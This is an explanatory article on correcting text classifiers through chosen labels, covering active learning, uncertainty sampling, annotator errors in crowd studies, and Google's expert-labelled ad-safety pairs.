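# How people correct a text classifier by labelling chosen examples

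## How a label moves a decision boundary

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to one or more categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Most classifiers learn from examples. Annotators (crowd workers, experts, sometimes the people who will use the result) label each text, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels as closely as it can. This in effect produces a line, called the decision boundary, between texts the classifier puts in one category and texts it puts in another. If the boundary is in the wrong place, people can move it by labelling more examples, and how well this works depends a good deal on which examples they label.

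Labelling takes time and money, so the choice of examples matters in practice too. In December 2024 and January 2025, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing (*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, 2025). Of the 138 respondents who had run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the lack of it remained a limiting factor.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a misplaced boundary in a classifier for toxic comments at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a very high toxicity score. Human raters had labelled the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and nothing suggests that they had labelled it badly. The problem was that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of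 comments overall. About one comment in ten was toxic, so on these rounded figures more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such identity terms harmlessly, all labelled "non-toxic". They assumed this label because published encyclopedia text is rarely abusive, then checked 1,000 passages by hand and confirmed it for 99.5% of them. For comparison, they trained another copy of the classifier with 4,620 article passages drawn at random. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, half toxic and half harmless, that put different identity terms into the same phrases. The score, which measures how often a classifier ranks a toxic text above a harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages and fell to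 0.946 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The gain is small on this measure, but both copies received the same number of extra examples, so the difference between them comes from which examples the team picked.

### Scoring a classifier, and the labels that count as correct

Suppose 10 of 100 comments are toxic, and a classifier flags 5 comments, of which 4 are toxic. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 4/5, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of toxic comments that it flagged, is 4/10, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53 here. The plain average is 0.60, so F1 is closer to the lower score.

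Plain accuracy is misleading when the category is rare. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a pie company. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100.

Precision is much easier to measure in the field than recall. *The Unfriendly Robot* (Punyon and Montrose, 2020) describes a classifier that flagged unfriendly comments for removal on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Over two months in 2019, its first version flagged 15,564 comments, and the site's moderators accepted 6,833 of those flags, or 43.9%. After the company retrained it, moderators accepted 25,695 of 35,341 flags, or 72.7%. These percentages are close to precision but not exact, because moderators sometimes removed a flagged comment for some other fault. To measure the first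 version's recall, someone would have had to read all 1.7 million comments that users posted in those two months.

All of these scores compare the classifier's output with labels that the evaluators treat as correct, called ground truth. These labels can be wrong. For its training and test data, Stack Overflow labelled every comment that users had flagged as offensive "unfriendly" and an equal number of random comments "not unfriendly". The classifier matched 85% of the test labels. When Punyon and Montrose read through its mistakes, they found that some were errors in the ground truth, including unfriendly comments that nobody had flagged and flagged comments that amounted to "Thank you".

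People also disagree about where the boundary should be. When Stack Overflow asked its employees to classify random comments, the median employee called 6.5% of them unfriendly, while the median among moderators and users was 3.5%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 comments as toxic, with 6 comments marked by both. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 92%. If each had marked 10 comments at random, they would agree on about 82. Kappa is therefore (92 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

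### What one label does to the weights

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for seeing the effect of a label. It assigns each word a number called a weight. To score a text, it multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias to get z. It converts z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). The decision boundary is where the probability is 0.5, which happens when z is zero.

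Training starts from arbitrary weights, often all zero, and corrects them one labelled text at a time:

**new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − predicted probability) × word count**

The label is 1 for texts in the category and 0 for the rest. The learning rate is a small number the engineer picks to set the step size. Jurafsky and Martin derive the rule by measuring how badly the prediction fits the label and moving each weight in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. In their worked example, the classifier sorts film reviews, all weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. A favourable review has three positive words and two negative ones. The predicted probability is 0.5 and the label is 1, so the weight for positive words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 and the weight for negative words rises by 0.10. The second change is in the wrong direction, and only later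 reviews with many negative words and an unfavourable label will undo it.

The bracket in the middle of the formula decides how much a label matters. Take a text whose label is 1, a word that occurs in it once, and a learning rate of 0.1:

| State of the classifier before the label | Predicted probability | Change in the word's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.99 | +0.001 |
| Uncertain | 0.50 | +0.050 |
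| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | +0.099 |

Confirming a label the classifier already gets right takes an annotator as much effort as settling a doubtful case, but has a fiftieth of the effect. Uncertainty sampling therefore gives the annotator the texts on which the classifier is least confident. It is the best-known form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next.

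Confidently wrong predictions would move the weights even further, but no algorithm can identify them in advance without knowing the labels. It can only compute the average size of the bracket, which is 2p(1 − p) if the classifier assigns probability p and its probabilities are reliable. This comes to 0.5 for a text at p = 0.5 and 0.02 for one at p = 0.99. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a family of methods that similarly choose texts by how much their labels are expected to change the model. The reasoning fails where the probabilities are unreliable, as they were for "I am a gay man". Uncertainty sampling does not prioritize texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so people have to look for them.

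The formula makes the same update whether a label is a valuable correction or a mistake. Suppose the text in the bottom row of the table, which the classifier scores at 0.99, really is toxic. If a tired annotator clicks "non-toxic", the weights move by 0.099 in the wrong direction.

A label also applies to the whole text, whatever the annotator had in mind. A toy version of the toxicity classifier, with invented weights of 2.5 for "gay", 0.3 for "man" and zero for other words, and a bias of −1, scores "I am a gay man" at 0.86. An annotator labels the sentence non-toxic. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first training pass lowers the bias and the weights of all five words by 0.086 each, which brings the score down to 0.78. Four more passes over the same sentence bring it to 0.43, on the non-toxic side of the boundary, but the weight of "gay" has fallen only to 2.16. Five sixths of the correction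 came from lowering the bias and the weights of the other four words, so "gay rights" still scores 0.69.

Lowering the weight of "gay" itself requires many harmless training texts that contain the word but vary the words around it. Jigsaw added roughly this kind of text, although its classifier was a neural network, which can take account of word combinations. Using pairs of texts that differ in a few words and have different labels takes fewer examples, because most of the change in weights then falls on the words that differ.

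Labelling is sometimes the wrong way to correct a classifier. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes how Italian Wikipedia's editors collected the mistakes of a classifier for damaging edits and sorted them by theme. One group involved the word "ha", which is laughter in English-language vandalism but means "has" in Italian. The engineers had put it on a list of informal words. When they took it off the Italian list, the classifier clearly improved. Several hundred labels might have achieved the same, but more slowly and with side effects on other words.

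### Finding a threshold by halving

Choosing examples well can reduce the number of labels a classifier needs, and the size of the reduction is easiest to see when there is only one thing to learn. Suppose that a single number between 0 and 1 measured how harsh a comment is, and that every comment above some threshold counted as toxic. The classifier would only have to find the threshold.

Suppose comments are scored from 0 to 1 and the threshold for "toxic" is 0.70. An annotator labels a comment at 0.50 "not toxic", so the threshold must be higher. The next comment comes from the middle of the remaining range, at 0.75, and the annotator labels it "toxic", which places the threshold between 0.50 and 0.75. The following comments come from 0.625 and 0.6875. Each label halves the interval, so after ten labels it is 1/1024 wide and the annotator has located the threshold to within about 0.001.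 Labelling random comments is much slower, because only the closest comment on each side of the threshold determines the interval. A thousand random comments lie about 0.001 apart on average, so the annotator needs on the order of a thousand labels to reach the same precision.

According to Settles, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε on this problem is proportional to 1/ε with random labelling and to log(1/ε) with halving. MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give a similar illustration, in which about 6 chosen labels are as effective as close to 100 random ones.

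In one dimension, uncertainty sampling carries out this halving search, since the least certain item is always the one nearest the current boundary. Real text has thousands of dimensions, at least one for each word, and the method saves fewer labels. Settles notes that for classifiers with a straight-line boundary, the number of labels needed can, in the worst case, grow as fast as with random labelling. In a test he reports on 2,000 online posts about baseball or hockey, uncertainty sampling reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels, while random choice reached 73%. This gain is worthwhile but far from a hundredfold saving in labels. Among the 33 annotation projects since 2020 in the survey by Romberg and colleagues, uncertainty sampling was the dominant strategy, and 28 of the 33 respondents said they would use active learning again.

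### The same search with one wrong answer

If the threshold is still 0.70 but the annotator wrongly labels the first comment, at 0.50, as toxic, the search discards everything above 0.50, including the true threshold. The annotator then correctly answers "not toxic" at 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and every later point, because all of them are below 0.70. After ten answers the search has settled at 0.50. If comments are spread evenly along the scale, the classifier now misclassifies the fifth of them that lie between 0.50 and 0.70.

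The record shows no sign of the error, because the nine correct answers are all consistent with a threshold at 0.50. Further questions would only refine this wrong threshold, since none of them would be about examples above 0.50. Halving is efficient because it never returns to a region it has ruled out, but this also makes the error permanent. A thousand random labels would have revealed the mistake at once, because about two hundred "not toxic" answers between 0.50 and 0.70 would have contradicted it.

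The damage depends on when the mistake happens. If only the second answer is wrong, at 0.75, the search ends at 0.75 and misclassifies 5% of comments. An error in the tenth answer has almost no effect. Mistakes on hard cases near the boundary therefore do little harm here, and the harmful mistake is a lapse of attention or a misread instruction on a comment that should have been easy. This fits slightly awkwardly with the view that annotator mistakes are mostly a matter of hard cases.

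One remedy is to ask again before discarding anything. The search in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) counts the answers of each kind at a location and shrinks the interval only when the difference between the counts is statistically significant. An annotator who errs one time in ten has only a 35% chance of answering ten questions correctly. Taking a majority vote of three independent answers to each question raises the chance of ten correct decisions to 75%, but this takes thirty answers instead of ten.

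A subtler remedy allows for error from the start by keeping a probability for every possible threshold and never ruling any out. The search always asks for a label at the median, the point with equal probability on either side. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this method to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over an unreliable channel. Assume again that one answer in ten is wrong. The mistaken "toxic" at 0.50 then leaves a 10% probability that the threshold lies higher. Each correct "not toxic" that follows raises this probability, to 18%, 32% and then 58%. The search therefore recovers from the mistake, and its fifth question comes from about 0.57, on the same side of 0.50 as the true threshold.

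Both remedies assume that mistakes are independent. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will give the same wrong answer three times, and repetition only makes that answer look well supported. Having a careful person label a random sample of comments catches more mistakes. If a fifth of all comments are on the wrong side of the boundary, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

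Letting the person choose examples can also help. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) analyses a setting in which a person answers questions about items the algorithm picks and can also supply a counterexample, an item that a candidate classifier gets wrong. In the example above, anyone who looked through the flagged comments for a harmless one would soon find it, say at 0.60. The benefit can be exponential when the category is a narrow interval on the line. Halving can't begin without an example from inside the interval, and if the interval covers 1% of the line, it takes about a hundred random questions on average to find one. A person who knows what the category looks like can supply an example straight away.

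### Picking texts, writing texts and showing hints

Apart from the learning rate, the designer of a labelling system can influence three parts of the update formula: the predicted probability, the word counts and the label. The systems in the later sections each influence one or more of them.

An algorithm can choose existing texts for people to label, mainly by using the classifier's predicted probabilities. It searches a pool of unlabelled texts for those whose labels are likely to move the boundary. The texts are real comments or messages, so annotators can normally understand them. But the pool may not contain the text that would help most. For example, harmless comments with the word "gay" were rare in Jigsaw's data, which is how the problem arose.

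Writing new texts gives control over the word counts. When an algorithm writes them, the method is called query synthesis. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Lang and Baum trained a network to recognise handwritten characters by generating images for people to label. Many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of different characters, so no label for them could be right. Settles expected that generating text this way might produce gibberish. Language models that write fluent prose have removed much of that obstacle, and people can also write or rewrite the texts themselves. It is still uncertain whether texts written for labelling resemble the ones the classifier will be used on.

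Showing annotators a cue, such as a highlighted word or a suggested answer, influences the label itself. Even small features of the setting can matter. Moderators had accepted offensive flags on about 0.1% of Stack Overflow's comments, but when the company asked moderators and users to classify comments, they called 3.5% unfriendly, about 33 times the rate. Punyon and Montrose point out that the people classifying comments were told to look for unfriendliness and saw each comment out of context, though the two groups of people also differed. Halfaker and Geiger describe a labelling tool for Wikipedia that hides who made an edit so that annotators won't judge the edit by its author.

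A suggested label can bias an annotator's correction, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the classifier scores a harmless comment at 0.99 for toxicity and the interface suggests "toxic". An annotator who judges independently enters 0, and each word's weight drops by 0.099. An annotator who accepts the suggestion enters 1, and each weight rises by 0.001. Accepting the suggestion therefore trains the classifier on its own error, on the kind of comment where a correction would change the weights most.

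## Choosing which texts to label when annotators make mistakes

Most experiments on active learning simulate the annotator. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal one each time the algorithm picks a text. Every answer is instant, free and, by definition, correct. Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, ran a simulation of this kind to train a classifier to identify book reviews among Amazon customer reviews. After 200 labels, it reached an F1 of 0.912 with uncertainty sampling and 0.831 with random choice. Training on all 10,000 available reviews gave only 0.927.

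That is a large saving, but it depends on 200 correct answers. Researchers who study annotators' mistakes have usually simulated those too, for instance by using a weak classifier's output as a careless annotator's answers. It was unclear how well either kind of simulation predicts results with real annotators.

### A test with real crowd labels

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (April 2026) reran eight algorithms on labels from crowd workers. They took 3,000 texts from each of three datasets: news articles in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), complaints about financial products in six categories, and Wikipedia film plots in four genres. Ten annotators labelled each news article and each complaint, and nine labelled each plot. Annotators earned 4 cents a text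 and could enter 0 if they were unsure.

On average, annotators labelled 74% of the news articles, 79% of the complaints and 56.5% of the film plots correctly. Accuracy varied widely between annotators, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points on news and 24 on plots.

The team had a full set of answers on file, so they could test any algorithm by looking up the answer an annotator had given whenever it picked that annotator for a text. Each run started with BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, trained on 500 correctly labelled texts. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm spent a budget of 100 units on labels from a pool of 2,500 texts. Each label cost between 1 and 10 units, and labels from more accurate annotators cost more. The team then tested the classifier on 10,000 other texts.

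Four of the algorithms treat every label as correct and send each text to a random annotator. They are random choice, entropy sampling (a form of uncertainty sampling), Coreset (which looks for texts that together represent the whole pool) and BADGE (which combines uncertainty with variety). The other four allow for mistakes. ActiveLab and Incremental collect several people's labels for the same text, while CEAL and ImpOr look for the best single annotator for each text.

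### How entropy sampling and ActiveLab choose

For each unlabelled text, entropy sampling computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the categories. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out. A news article with 25% on each of four categories has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with 97% on "sports" and 1% on each of the others has 0.24 bits. The algorithm requests labels for the texts with the highest entropy and adds them to the training data without ever checking whether they are correct.

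ActiveLab, which Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, introduced, can also go back to texts that already have labels. In each round it merges the labels for each text into a consensus label and trains the classifier on the results. It has no answer key, so it estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with others who labelled the same texts:

**weight = 1 − (1 − agreement) / (1 − baseline)**

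The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If it is 0.25, an annotator who agrees with the others 85% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, one who agrees 55% of the time gets 0.4, and one who agrees 25% of the time gets zero. The classifier's weight is calculated with the same formula, using how often it matches the consensus, and the result is then multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per text.

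ActiveLab then scores each text with a weighted average of estimates of the probability that its consensus label is right. One estimate is the classifier's probability for that label. Each annotator who labelled the text adds another, which is P if they chose the consensus label and (1 − P)/(K − 1) if they didn't. P is how often a typical annotator matches the consensus, and K is the number of categories. The average also includes a fixed estimate of 1/K, with the weight of an average annotator, which lowers the scores of texts with few labels. If a text has no labels, ActiveLab uses the classifier's top category as the consensus. Annotators label the texts with the lowest scores next.

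Suppose there are four categories, P is 0.7, the classifier's weight is 1.0 and the average annotator's weight is 0.6. An annotator with a weight of 0.4 has labelled two of the following four articles:

| Classifier's top category | Annotator's label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "World", at 0.50 | None | 0.406 |
| "World", at 0.90 | "Business" | 0.545 |
| "World", at 0.90 | None | 0.656 |
| "World", at 0.90 | "World" | 0.665 |

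The method first selects the article that the classifier is unsure about, as uncertainty sampling would. It then selects the disputed article for a second label before selecting a new article for its first. Entropy sampling would never return to the disputed article.

Until that second opinion arrives, the consensus for the disputed article is "world", because the classifier's prediction outweighs the annotator's label. If the annotator was right, the classifier will for now train on its own mistake instead of the correction. Goh and Mueller recognise that overconfident predictions can reinforce themselves in this way, and in every round they rescale the classifier's probabilities to fit the annotators' labels.

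ActiveLab doesn't specify which annotator should label each text. Goh and Mueller left this open because they thought assigning annotators to texts was too rigid for many projects. CEAL evaluates every pairing of a text with an annotator and repeatedly takes the best one, while ImpOr chooses the pairings by solving an optimisation problem. Both methods have to trade price against accuracy. With a budget of 100 units, an annotator who costs 10 per label and is right 90% of the time supplies, on average, nine correct labels and one wrong one. An annotator who costs 5 per label and is right 70% of the time supplies fourteen correct labels and six wrong ones. The better choice depends on how much damage a wrong label does.

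### What happened with real mistakes

Totakura and colleagues found that algorithms that allow for mistakes generally produced more accurate classifiers than those that don't. Relabelling also generally worked better than searching for the best annotator. On news texts, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr all significantly outperformed entropy sampling, Coreset and BADGE. On complaints, ActiveLab did significantly better than Incremental and ImpOr. On film plots, Incremental came first and ImpOr came last.

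Their explanation is that a few mostly correct labels can be more useful than many unreliable ones. Incremental involves paying several people to label each text, so the budget covered only about four film plots per round, but about three of the four ended up with the correct label. With ImpOr, the budget covered about 28 plots per round, but fewer than half of the labels were correct.

This explanation fits film plots, where annotators were least accurate, but not news, where ImpOr was among the best methods even though only about 3 of the 10 articles it chose in each round received a correct label. The news results are hard to interpret anyway, because the classifier hardly improved. ImpOr's accuracy rose from about 88.6% to just above 89%, so nearly all of its final accuracy came from the 500 clean labels it started with. When the team started with only 50 or 100 clean labels, ActiveLab's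 accuracy did rise from round to round.

Random choice also did better than the general finding suggests. The main experiment compares algorithms designed to handle annotator mistakes with random choice twelve times, four on each dataset. By my count of the published significance tests, the algorithm was significantly better in four of these comparisons: ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr on complaints, and Incremental on film plots. On news, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr were not significantly better than random choice with a budget of 100 units, but they were when the team changed the budget to 50, 200 or 300.

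Relabelling can't correct a mistake that every annotator makes. All ten annotators disagreed with the official label on 89 of the 3,000 news articles. One of these articles reported that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. Nine annotators labelled it business and one labelled it sports, but the official label is "world". Most readers would probably agree with the nine, so some of the measured annotator error is really error, or at least arbitrariness, in the official labels.

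The team also repeated the news experiment with ten ordinary classifiers in place of the annotators, as earlier studies had done. Their accuracies ranged from 56% to 83%, similar to people's. But for most algorithms the accuracy of the trained model now stayed flat or fell, and ImpOr peaked at 88.2%. This is probably because the substitute annotators had been trained on the same 500 texts as BERT, so their labels gave BERT little new information. Human annotators who are wrong a quarter of the time can still add knowledge of the news that isn't in those texts.

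### Whether uncertain texts are harder to label

If the texts that confuse a classifier also confuse people, uncertainty sampling will collect more wrong labels than random choice. The crowd data allow a fairly direct test, because entropy sampling, BADGE and random choice all used random annotators. The following figures, calculated from the averages that Totakura and colleagues report, show how often a chosen text received a correct label:

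| Method of choosing texts | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Entropy sampling | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| BADGE | 71% | 73% | 57% |

Annotators' labels were correct 5 to 7 percentage points less often when entropy sampling chose the texts. Each percentage is based on only about 550 to 600 answers, so the gap on any one dataset could be partly chance, but it appears in all three. BADGE, which spreads its choices over different kinds of uncertain text, shows no such drop.

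A 5-point gap in annotator accuracy matters more than it seems, because in a two-category task a wrong label on a text at probability 0.5 cancels a correct label on a similar text. At 71% accuracy, 100 labels contain 71 correct and 29 wrong ones, a surplus of 42 correct labels. At 66%, the surplus is 32, about a quarter less. This is only a rough guide for the three crowd datasets, which have more than two categories, but the chosen texts have to be noticeably more informative to make up for the extra wrong labels.

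An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005) examined astronomy texts in which more than one annotator had marked names and other entities. Annotators agreed less often on the passages that active learning had selected, and took longer per word. Hachey and colleagues still concluded that active learning was worthwhile overall. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, people who had used active learning named hard annotation cases as their most common obstacle, followed by having several annotators.

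### Savings in labels and savings in minutes

Studies usually report savings as a number of labels, which assumes that every label takes the same effort. Suppose a random text takes 20 seconds to label and a chosen one takes 30, and that active learning needs 60 labels where random choice needs 100. Active learning then saves 40% of the labels but only 10% of the time, because it takes 30 minutes and random choice takes a little over 33. If chosen texts took 35 seconds each, active learning would be slower than random choice.

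Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, measured annotation time in a language documentation project. They compared an expert with a non-expert, and varied how texts were chosen and whether a classifier suggested labels. The expert did best with uncertainty sampling, while the non-expert did best with random choice plus suggestions. With only one person of each kind, the difference may reflect personal habits rather than expertise. Still, uncertainty sampling, the usual recommendation, was the wrong choice for one of the two annotators, and counting labels without measuring time could have hidden this.

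The crowd study of 2026 paid for labels according to the annotator's accuracy, not the time spent. The instructions estimated 20 to 25 hours for 3,000 texts, or 24 to 30 seconds each, and the pay was the same for an obvious text as for a puzzling one. A project that pays this way spends no more when hard texts take longer, because the annotators aren't paid for the extra minutes.

Choosing the texts takes time too. On news, CEAL took about 24 minutes of computation per round to select about 16 articles, and an annotator could have labelled about 50 in that time. ActiveLab took less than two minutes and entropy sampling 13 seconds. Annotators need not sit idle during the wait, though, and more than half of the respondents in Romberg and colleagues' survey would accept a delay of up to a day between rounds.

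### Reusing texts chosen for another model

A labelled dataset often outlasts the classifier it was collected for. Settles warned that a dataset is tied to the model used to select its examples and may be less useful for a different kind of model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that researchers still rarely check for this problem.

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared active learning with random choice, using four text datasets and three kinds of classifier that were standard at the time. When the same kind of model chose the texts and learned from them, active learning gave better accuracy than random choice in 60.9% of the results. When one kind of model chose the texts and another learned from them, this fell to 37.5%. For example, an LSTM, a type of neural network, sorted film reviews with 67.2%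 accuracy when trained on random texts, 67.0% when trained on texts it had chosen itself, and 65.1% when trained on texts chosen by a simpler linear classifier. Texts chosen by one kind of model helped another more reliably when the task was to mark names in a text.

The problem is smaller for the language models that replaced those classifiers. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) used texts chosen with one of three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to train another. Of 72 transfers, 40 gave significantly better results than random texts over the whole course of training, 15 made no clear difference and 17 were worse. After the first 500 or so labels, only 5 were worse.

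The method of choosing texts mattered more than the pair of models. Entropy sampling accounted for 11 of the 17 bad transfers and BADGE for 2. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that entropy sampling covers the decision boundary one patch at a time, because texts similar to an uncertain text are usually uncertain too. Different models would start with different patches, so a small dataset would suit only the model that chose it. By 1,500 labels, the patches would have largely joined up. BADGE would mostly avoid this problem because it samples along the whole boundary from the start.

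Chosen texts are also unsuitable for measuring a classifier's performance, whichever model chose them. In the simulation with book reviews, Levonian and colleagues estimated performance from the labelled texts, as an ordinary user would have to. The estimate was noisy but right on average with random texts, while with uncertainty sampling it was too low and fell as more labels came in, even though the classifier was improving. A user who trusted the estimate might have abandoned a classifier that was already working. Avoiding this requires labelling a separate random sample, which offsets some of the labelling saved by choosing texts.

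### The 2025 grid of 4.6 million settings

Published comparisons of active-learning methods often contradict one another. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why by running nearly all of the 4,636,800 combinations of 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection methods, three types of classifier, six batch sizes and 100 starting conditions. This took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. The datasets were general-purpose, without a focus on text, and each requested label was looked up in the dataset instead of being supplied by an annotator.

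Only margin sampling did better overall than random choice. It picks the texts with the smallest difference in probability between the two most probable categories. Suppose a classifier gives one text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and another 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Margin sampling would pick the first text, whose label will help place the boundary between two particular categories, while entropy sampling would pick the second, where the probability is spread more widely.

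For most datasets the differences between methods were below 1%, and details of the software often mattered more than the method. Two implementations of the QUIRE algorithm produced results with a correlation of only 0.445. When there are only two categories, margin and entropy sampling should choose identical texts, so any difference between them must come from the implementation or from chance. The overall ranking also penalises slow or faulty software, because runs that crashed or took more than five minutes per round scored zero.

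Gonsior and colleagues then drew random subsets of their results to see how large an experiment must be to rank methods reliably. Below about 2,000 combinations, the ranking could easily contradict the one from the full grid, and from about 4,000 the two agreed closely. Five of the 17 earlier comparisons they list covered fewer than 1,000 combinations. The main experiment in the 2026 crowd study tested eight algorithms on three datasets with three runs of each, or 72 combinations, so its ranking could easily change with other datasets or classifiers. Its finding that labels on uncertain texts are less accurate is more reliable, since it concerns the annotators and was similar on all three datasets.

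### Language models as annotators

Choosing texts carefully matters less if a language model can label the whole pool for a few dollars. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 80% of the respondents who had run short of labelled data agreed that many problems would still require training on labelled examples. Only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI would work for their own tasks. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in more than a third of cases.

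This is weak evidence about the current situation, because the survey closed in January 2025 and language models have improved greatly since. Its organisers also emailed 601 people who had written papers on active learning, a group unlikely to call the method obsolete. The crowd study doesn't settle the question either, because its artificial annotators were simple classifiers such as decision trees, which encode far less knowledge than a language model.

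Cheap labels from a language model remove the need to ration labels, but they can still contain systematic errors. A model that misunderstands a category will probably mislabel similar texts in the same way, and asking it again is unlikely to help. Someone still has to find and correct those errors, and active learning can help by choosing which of the model's labels a person should check. Experts at Google do a version of this checking for advertising safety.

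## Google's ad-safety classifiers: experts label the most confusable pairs

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, far more than people could have read. Large language models can classify ads well, but running one on every ad costs too much. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) describe a cheaper way to detect sexual content. From 400 million images collected over a month, they sent about 400,000 to a large model and copied its labels to near-identical images. They considered training a small classifier instead, but Google's reviewers had little time, so labelling the data would have been expensive.

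A year and a half later, Krause and Chang (2025), two members of Google's ads staff, described their method in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. They replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with a few hundred from policy experts. They used the experts' labels to fine-tune small language models, which means training existing models a little further for one task. Needing fewer labels also makes it quicker to retrain a classifier when advertising policy changes.

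### How the procedure finds its pairs

The procedure begins with a language model that has not been trained specifically for the task. Engineers give it a description of, say, clickbait, and it labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of them at this stage.

Software then groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and separately clusters those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given similar ads opposite labels and may not be distinguishing the two classes reliably. From each overlap, the procedure sends experts the most similar pairs of ads with different labels. If the experts don't have time for every pair, it prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads.

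Suppose the model labels "The one vegetable cardiologists won't touch" clickbait and "Five vegetables cardiologists recommend" benign. If the experts agree with both labels, the boundary must lie between two very similar ads, which narrows down its position. If they call both ads clickbait, the second label was wrong and their answer corrects the classifier. Either way, the pair works much like a minimal pair, except that both texts are real ads rather than examples written for the purpose.

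The procedure splits the experts' labels at random into two sets. One set is used to fine-tune the model, and the other to measure its agreement with the experts. The procedure then repeats with the fine-tuned model until its agreement with the experts either matches their agreement with one another or stops rising.

Comparing neighbours can catch some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses, and such mistakes can be common. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Those trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more than 90% confident in 11–30% of their mistakes, compared with 2–14% for those trained on a smaller set of human labels.

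Google's procedure can still miss a new kind of scam. If the model labels every ad for that scam benign, no nearby clickbait cluster overlaps with those ads, so experts receive no pairs from that region.

Krause and Chang also don't say whether the experts saw the two ads in each pair side by side. An expert who did, and who knew that the procedure picks pairs with opposite labels, would have a reason to give them opposite labels. This would raise the experts' agreement with one another, and probably with the model, without making any label more accurate.

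### What the experiment found

Krause and Chang tested two of Google's small language models, Gemini Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion. Each model learned two tasks, one easier and one harder. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. They scored everything with Cohen's kappa because even policy experts disagree about such ads and there was no ground truth for measuring precision and recall.

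| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, chosen pairs with expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, chosen pairs with expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% in relative terms. About 40% of the curated ads were positive (clickbait, in the running example). If the model also flagged about 40%, it went from agreeing with an expert on roughly 69% of ads to 79% on the easier task, and from 63% to 70% on the harder one. Two experts would agree on about 90% of ads.

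The smaller model did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, which can count as a success. On the harder task, though, the equal scores may only mean that the model was too weak to learn from either set of labels. It agreed with the experts on only about 58% of ads in that task, by the same calculation, and labelling every ad benign would have given 60% agreement.

The reduction in training data was large, but well short of the 10,000 times in the title. Krause and Chang count about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, which are reductions of about 220 times and 400 times. They round this to three orders of magnitude. The 10,000 figure refers to production systems with larger models, for which they give no sample sizes or scores.

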